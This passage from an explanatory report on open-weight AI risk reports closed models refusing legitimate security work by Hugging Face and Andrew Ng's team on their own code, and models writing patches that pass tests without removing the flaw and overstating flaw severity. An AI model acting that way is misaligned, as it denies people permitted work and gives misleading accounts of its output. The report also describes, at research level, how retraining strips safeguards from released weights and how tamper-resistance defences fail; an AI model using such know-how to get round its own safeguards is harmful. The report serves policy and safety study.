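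Moonshot's aim was modest. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The release met that standard, but this is another baseline that moves as closed models improve. Moonshot may also have had reasons besides safety, since about a week earlier China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that use AI to find software flaws.

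Even so, other developers could usefully copy how Moonshot tested the measure. The company trained the model with and without the material and published both scores, so outsiders could see how little the measure had achieved.

### Training a model to resist changes

Filtering has to happen before or during training, and training a large model again is extremely expensive, so many researchers have looked for ways to protect a finished model. Some try to make it "unlearn" a subject. One such method, called circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity only when a dangerous subject comes up. Other researchers simulate an attacker's retraining while they adjust the model, so that it learns to resist actual attempts.

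The inventors of these methods often report that their models withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Other researchers who test the methods usually get worse results. According to Casper and colleagues, the most that an outside team has confirmed is resistance to several hundred training steps. In his talk, Casper put the usual limit lower, at a few dozen steps, or "maybe a couple hundred at best".

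The inventors' claims differ from these results partly because researchers have no standard way to measure the size of an attack, and variously count steps, examples, words or computing time. In the *Deep Ignorance* attacks, each step used 16 examples, so several hundred steps would amount to several thousand examples. But some defences do fail much sooner than their inventors expected. TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, struggled when two other teams attacked it. It also made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated subjects.

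People who design defences tend to overrate them because they train and test them against a narrow range of attacks. A small change in the attacker's settings can defeat a method that looked strong. A real attacker can try many settings and needs only one to work, while the developer has to choose a defence before publishing the weights and can't improve the copies that people already have.

Researchers have also tried teaching models false information, so that the models would confidently give wrong answers about dangerous procedures. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude to insert errors into their biological documents, then added the altered documents to the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone. The models often scored higher on the real questions afterwards, perhaps because the false documents still made them familiar with the subject and better at guessing.

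Combining methods is more promising. Circuit breaking is weak against retraining, but it did stop models from using dangerous papers supplied to them, which filtering can't do. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking were the hardest to attack overall. But every combination of defences failed when the team both retrained the models and gave them the papers, as a serious attacker presumably would.

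### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a separate part

Filtering withholds knowledge from everyone, including scientists whom the developer would trust with it. The work by Anthropic and AE Studio that Amodei mentioned in July offers a way around this. During training, the developer steers dangerous knowledge into a dedicated part of the model. It can delete that part before publishing the weights and keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted users. Thinking Machines is studying the same possibility.

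Removing the part of a model that holds dangerous knowledge before publication works only if the rest of the model hasn't also learned that knowledge and an attacker can't cheaply rebuild the missing part. A convincing test would retrain the published model much as *Deep Ignorance* did. Even a model that passed perfectly would share one of filtering's weaknesses, because it could still use information from a dangerous paper that somebody gave it.

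The method looks more suitable for biology than for hacking. The facts needed to make a virus more dangerous come from a fairly small specialist literature, so a developer has some chance of confining them to one part of a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that much of hacking ability is ordinary programming skill, which a developer would not want to remove. The developer would also need to keep the removed part secure, because a thief could add it back to the public weights.

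In a related approach, the developer publishes most of a model but keeps the remaining layers on its own servers, so nobody can run the complete model without its help. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, and that researchers know little about how well larger ones would resist reconstruction. The two parts would also have to communicate for every token the model generates, which would slow it down. Because the developer could cut off a user at any time, a split model would lose much of what people want from open weights. Splitting a model makes more sense as a temporary stage before full release.

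### Platform rules and tracing

When safeguards inside a model fail, sites that host models can still make misuse harder by refusing the most harmful ones. But Casper and colleagues write that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify models that break their rules, because people may upload thousands of new ones in a day. Testing each for hidden abilities would be expensive. The 7,000 stripped models that Casper counted suggest that platforms either can't keep up or are willing to host most of them.

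People who run open models can add their own filters, such as Mistral's Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral says it performs as well as models seven times its size. A school could use it to keep a chatbot from giving pupils dangerous advice, but an attacker would run the chatbot's model without it.

Tracing could help investigators after something has gone wrong. Researchers have developed three main tools:

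- *Watermarks* hidden in a model's weights or behaviour, which identify it later
- *Heritage tests*, which compare two sets of weights to see whether one model descends from the other
- *Proofs of training*, which use cryptography to show how a developer trained a model, for example that it left out certain data

No method of tracing a model's origin is ready for wide use. Ordinary changes, such as compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware, can make watermarks undetectable. Comparing two models takes little computing, but mapping the descent of every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and current tests have trouble with models made by merging several others. Proofs of training need far too much computing for large models.

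Even a perfect heritage test would have limited use in a criminal investigation, because it requires a copy of the suspect model. A hacker who breaks into a hospital may leave traces of the attack, but not the weights of the model used to plan it. The test would be more useful against someone who publishes a modified model or a company that breaks a licence.

### Sixteen unsolved problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, which show how much basic work remains:

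| Stage | What researchers still need to find out |
|---|---|
| Training data (3 problems) | Which dangers filtering can prevent; how to filter many languages, images and very large datasets; whether a model can work out dangerous things from harmless data |
| Training methods (3) | How to remove knowledge so that retraining won't restore it; how to change a model's beliefs without side effects; how to stop it from using dangerous documents |
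| Testing (4) | How to compare tests fairly; which modifications show the worst case; which attacks and defences matter most; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release (3) | Whether split models are secure; how to make them fast and cheap enough; whether special hardware or encryption can help |
| Tracing (3) | How to make watermarks last; how to trace descent on a large scale; how to make proofs of training affordable |

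Some of these problems look like ones that money and engineering could solve. Better filters, for example, would remove fewer harmless documents. Others may have no solution. Casper and colleagues say it isn't clear whether models can be made resistant enough to meaningfully hinder misuse, and that further training may never be able to deeply remove some kinds of knowledge once a model has learned them.

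Few developers seem to be trying very hard to make safeguards survive release. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language models released in 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing the effects of tampering with the model. None mentioned training a model to resist tampering. Companies may do more than they report, but outsiders can't learn from unpublished work.

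Developers have little incentive to make their models tamper-resistant. Tamper resistance costs money and may make a model slightly worse, and customers have little reason to pay for it because it mostly protects other people. Some developers of open models also threaten outside testers with legal terms or put technical obstacles in their way. Governments could change these incentives by requiring developers to report how their models perform after tampering.

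### What defenders would lose

A safeguard that removes knowledge removes it for everyone, so a filter that hinders an attacker may also hinder a vaccine researcher. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did little harm to their models' knowledge of harmless biology, which they tested with school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genomics because these overlapped too much with the knowledge they were trying to remove. The result suggests that a filtered model would still be useful to a biology student, but it does not show how useful the model would be to a virologist.

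A virologist could make up for some of the missing knowledge by giving the model the relevant papers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that closed developers could train a model without the sensitive knowledge and connect it to a restricted library when a trusted user logs in. With open weights, nobody can check who is supplying the papers, so an attacker could use the same method. If a developer tries to stop attackers by blocking the model's ability to learn from documents, it will also hinder virologists.

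Computer security is harder still, because defenders often need the skill that a developer would want to remove. To decide which of a hundred flaws to repair first, a security team may have to find out which ones an attacker could use. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check old software that otherwise gets little attention. If that is right, its removals presumably made K3.1 Pro somewhat worse at this too. Both the loss and the gain in safety were probably small, because the model kept most of its ability.

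A developer could publish the weaker model and give vetted defenders the stronger one through its own service. That would suit a company willing to send its code to Moonshot, but it would not have helped Hugging Face in July 2026, when it wanted to keep its attack data in-house.

The case for removing knowledge is therefore much stronger in biology than in software security. Relatively few people need to know how to make a virus more dangerous, and most of them work in institutions that a developer could identify. Millions of people write and maintain software, and many of them would be worse off with a model that had no knowledge of how attacks work. A developer of open models could reasonably filter biology heavily and hacking lightly, and rely on delayed release to give software defenders time to prepare.

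## What open access has given defenders and safety researchers

Researchers who judge releases by marginal risk ask what an open model lets people do that they couldn't do already. The benefits of openness should be judged the same way. If a scientist could have made a discovery through an ordinary paid service, or a security team could have found a flaw with a closed model, publishing the weights contributed little to either result.

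### Research that needs the weights

Anyone with an account can ask a closed model questions and study its answers, but some safety research needs more than that.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to use those numbers to predict something about the text, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe also works on new statements, the model's internal activity contains that information, whether or not its answers reveal it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence from such methods that language models represent space and time internally, and that they sometimes represent truth in a simple, consistent way. The work on space and time used Llama 2, which anyone could download. The honesty test that the United Nations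 panel described is based on the same idea as the work on truth.

Other researchers retrain a model to see how its behaviour changes. O'Brien and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance*, but they had to train their own models first, so the study depended more on open research tools and data than on any company publishing its weights.

Published weights also let outsiders check claims about a model without the developer's help. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after Z.ai released the model. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without using the developers' own services, so it did not have to send them its test questions. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to do well on them.

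It is hard to say how much safety research relies on open models. Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that most academic work on evaluating AI had historically used models with open weights, data and methods, but they gave no figure. AISI, which also tests closed models, says that some of its Model Transparency team's work requires access to the weights.

Much of this research doesn't need the most powerful model. A researcher developing a better probe can start with an older or smaller one. Someone eventually has to check whether the result holds for larger models, which is a good reason to want capable open ones. But each new release probably adds less to research than the first good open models did.

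### What an auditor can't learn by asking questions

Casper and colleagues make the stronger claim that an auditor can't rigorously examine a model just by sending it requests and reading its replies.

An auditor can't test every input a model might receive, so they have to guess which ones matter. With the weights, they can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a failure. This can turn up gibberish prompts that no human tester would have thought of. The auditor can also alter the model's internal activity directly. A model that still behaves well under these tests gives better grounds for confidence than one that has only passed a list of questions.

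Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that panders to its users' politics. An auditor without the weights can look for pandering in a sample of conversations, but more conversations might always show something different. With the weights, the auditor can also train a probe on the model's internal activity to detect whether a user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If no probe can detect this, the chatbot is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to those views.

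An auditor who can only send requests to a chatbot also can't study the model separately from the filters around it. If the chatbot refuses to help with a weapon, the auditor may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked the question. Asking the chatbot why doesn't help much, because models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

A full audit requires more than the weights. Casper and colleagues want auditors to also see the training data, the documentation and the results of the developer's internal tests. For example, researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. Most open-weight releases do not include their training data.

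*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends the simpler kind of audit, in which the auditor only sends requests to the system. This works with any AI system, is easy to repeat, shows how the system behaves and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. But the paper treats this access as the minimum an auditor should have, and examines when stronger access is necessary. That is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say.

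### Could vetted researchers get the rest?

Casper and colleagues argue for deeper access, which is not the same as publishing the weights. They suggest several ways to let auditors work on a closed model without giving them a copy:

- *Remote access.* The auditor runs tests on the developer's servers through a special research interface. Alternatively, the auditor designs the tests on a mock version of the model and the developer runs them on the real one.
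- *Secure rooms.* The auditor works at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities this way, with more than 300 experts from about 80 countries.
- *Legal duties.* Auditors sign confidentiality agreements and avoid conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do.

Comparing these arrangements with an open-weight release shows what publication adds:

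| What the researcher wants to do | Ordinary paid service | Secure deep access | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model's answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read or alter its internal activity | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Retrain it to look for hidden abilities | Only if the service offers fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Study its training data and internal test results | No | If the developer shares them | If the developer shares them |
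| Keep a copy and work without permission | No | No | Yes |

The last row matters least for a formal audit, because a developer could let auditors do everything that open weights would allow and also show them confidential records that it would never publish. The need for rigorous audits is therefore a weak reason to release a dangerous model.

Developers have to agree to give auditors this access, and Casper and colleagues say that, without a legal requirement, companies have strong incentives to limit what auditors see. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, which Casper and colleagues call an unsubstantiated claim. Remote access also needs more research, since an auditor who sees enough of the model's internal calculations might be able to reconstruct the weights.

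The last row of the table matters more for exploratory research. An auditor usually looks for problems somebody has already thought of, whereas a student with a downloaded model can follow an odd result for months, and critics can repeat the work on the same model. No vetting scheme is likely to admit everyone who might find something useful. Vetted access therefore looks like a good substitute for open access when auditing the most dangerous models, if the law requires it, but a poor one when researchers are trying out new ideas.

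### When closed models refused to help

Computer security offers a more direct test, because defenders sometimes have to choose between open and closed models during an emergency. After the July 2026 attack on its servers, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 when closed models blocked its requests.

The closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to a later company report quoted by Fortune (2026). Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose a capable model that they can run themselves, and to vet it before an attack. That is good advice for a company with plenty of servers, but a small business would have to rent some or use a weaker model.

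Andrew Ng soon reported a similar problem in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026), which describes a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source AI assistant that he and a colleague had released. His team tried Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One stopped work early, and the other would have continued only with a less capable model. The team then completed the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng does not say how many flaws the review found.

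OpenWorker's code is public, so a criminal looking for a way to attack its users could ask for the same help examining it as Ng did. A closed developer that can't tell the two apart has to refuse both or help both. Refusing therefore has a security benefit, though it didn't help Ng, who wrote that he could think of none in refusing to help a team examine its own code.

Vetting users would let an AI developer help defenders without also helping attackers. In May 2026 Anthropic described a verification programme that lets security professionals use its models without certain safeguards, but a company has to enrol in advance, before it needs the help.

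In an earlier letter, *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Ng called the Hugging Face case a clear example of why open models make cyber defence easier. The case does show this for one company in one week, but both accounts come from committed supporters of open models, and they don't show how often defenders run into this problem.

### More than 10,000 flaws behind a gate

Anthropic tried the opposite approach with Project Glasswing, its restricted release of Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in less than seven weeks. Cloudflare, a web performance and security company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

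In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic expects people to trust it without seeing the details. Mozilla's experience suggests that Mythos is better, although the team may also have searched harder the second time. The partners still found the flaws, even if Schneier is right about Mythos.

They also found them before comparable open weights existed. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners.

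When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it launched its own ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. This total is not comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic's covers only serious flaws and comes from a large group of partners working mainly on their own software.

Z.ai published its list before it released the weights, so the flaws on it, like those found through Glasswing, were found while access to the model was restricted. The list shows that a developer of open models can search for flaws before a release, as a developer of closed models can. Evidence for the benefits of open weights would have to come from people who downloaded GLM-5.3 and found flaws that defenders with restricted access had missed.

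### Finding flaws and fixing them

A count of reported flaws can mislead because some reports are wrong. Blanco gives an extreme example from the paper on CyberGym, a hacking test, in which people checked 759 crashes and confirmed only nine new flaws.

The best figures on repairs come from Anthropic's scans of open-source software. Anthropic (2026) publishes them on a dashboard, which showed the following on 2 November:

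| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that maintainers received reports about | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. More than 3,000 of the reports had gone to them without an independent check, so some of the flaws may not be real.

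VulnCheck's critical review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted only 217 repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that this figure covers only the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, while Anthropic's larger total includes flaws that maintainers repaired without replying to the report. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repaired in their own products. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain its harsh tone. Anthropic has an equally clear interest in its own project's success.

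On either count, far fewer flaws have been fixed than found. VulnCheck found that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between 8 September and 2 November but marked only 15 more as fixed.

Much of the work falls on volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Stenberg had examined 34 of them by early November. Nineteen were not security flaws, and he had confirmed only six, all of low severity. Claude also tends to overstate the severity of flaws. In one analysis that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that high.

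Anthropic acknowledged the problem in May, when it said that some maintainers had asked it to slow down and that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described human checking as the bottleneck and announced free scans for projects that ask for them. The service lets maintainers choose whether to take part, but leaves them with more of the checking.

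Flaws get fixed faster when the people who find them own the software. In the first three weeks of another Anthropic product, business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. Careful checking also seems to help. KIberblick runs a small scanning project that verifies each flaw and supplies evidence before reporting it. KIberblick says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, though 120 flaws are much easier to check than 38,000.

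AI models can also write repairs, but they are less reliable at it. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complicated flaws. Both had a low success rate. They often blocked some ways of exploiting a flaw and missed others, or wrote code that passed the tests without removing the cause. The models might have done better on simpler flaws.

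Open weights don't remove these bottlenecks, and they may add to them. Anthropic can slow its reports when a maintainer asks, but if thousands of people scan the same project with GLM-5.3, no single company can control how fast the reports arrive.

### Who gains first

Gated access lets selected defenders benefit first. An open release reaches everyone on the same day, which favours attackers at first because they can exploit a flaw while defenders are still fixing it.

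Different people also find the same flaws. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 in the two months before November. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the flaw first. Attackers could also find the same flaws, and they would keep quiet about them.

This makes the timing of GLM-5.3's release look risky. Blanco reports that on 18 August, 2,383 of the 2,436 flaws on Z.ai's list were still under embargo, meaning their details were kept secret to give maintainers time to fix them. By convention, researchers wait up to 90 days before publishing a new flaw. Z.ai released the weights about two weeks after that August date, and anyone could then search the same software with the same model. Maintainers may have fixed some of the flaws by then, but Anthropic's average for fixing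 a single serious flaw is two weeks.

The results so far are more reassuring than that suggests. VulnCheck traced the discovery of 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. If these flaws were exploited at the 2026 rate for all recorded flaws, about 1.4%, the number would be six. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign in these figures that attackers are making heavy use of the discoveries. Garrity takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could exploit them.

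Z.ai's own tests also suggest that an open model might favour defenders. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 at finding known flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but much lower at building attacks (54.4% against 78%). A maintainer mostly needs to find flaws, while an attacker needs to do both. Anthropic's tests found a much smaller gap between GLM-5.3 and the older Mythos Preview, so this advantage may not be large, and it will shrink as open models improve.

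In the long run, defenders have an advantage regardless of who gets a model first, because they can scan new code before releasing it and fix some flaws before attackers ever see them. Anthropic expects this to make software far more secure eventually, after a dangerous period in which people find flaws faster than they fix them. Open models could extend the benefit to developers who can't afford a closed model or whose code is too sensitive to send to another company.

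For software, the most useful order is probably gated access first and open weights later, once maintainers have had time to make repairs. The main drawback is for defenders without gated access. Glasswing had room for about 200 organisations after its expansion in June, and a hospital or small software company left out had to manage with weaker models until the stronger ones became available. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic combined its programmes for defenders into three levels of access in October. By then, anyone with enough hardware had been able to run GLM-5.3 for more than a month.
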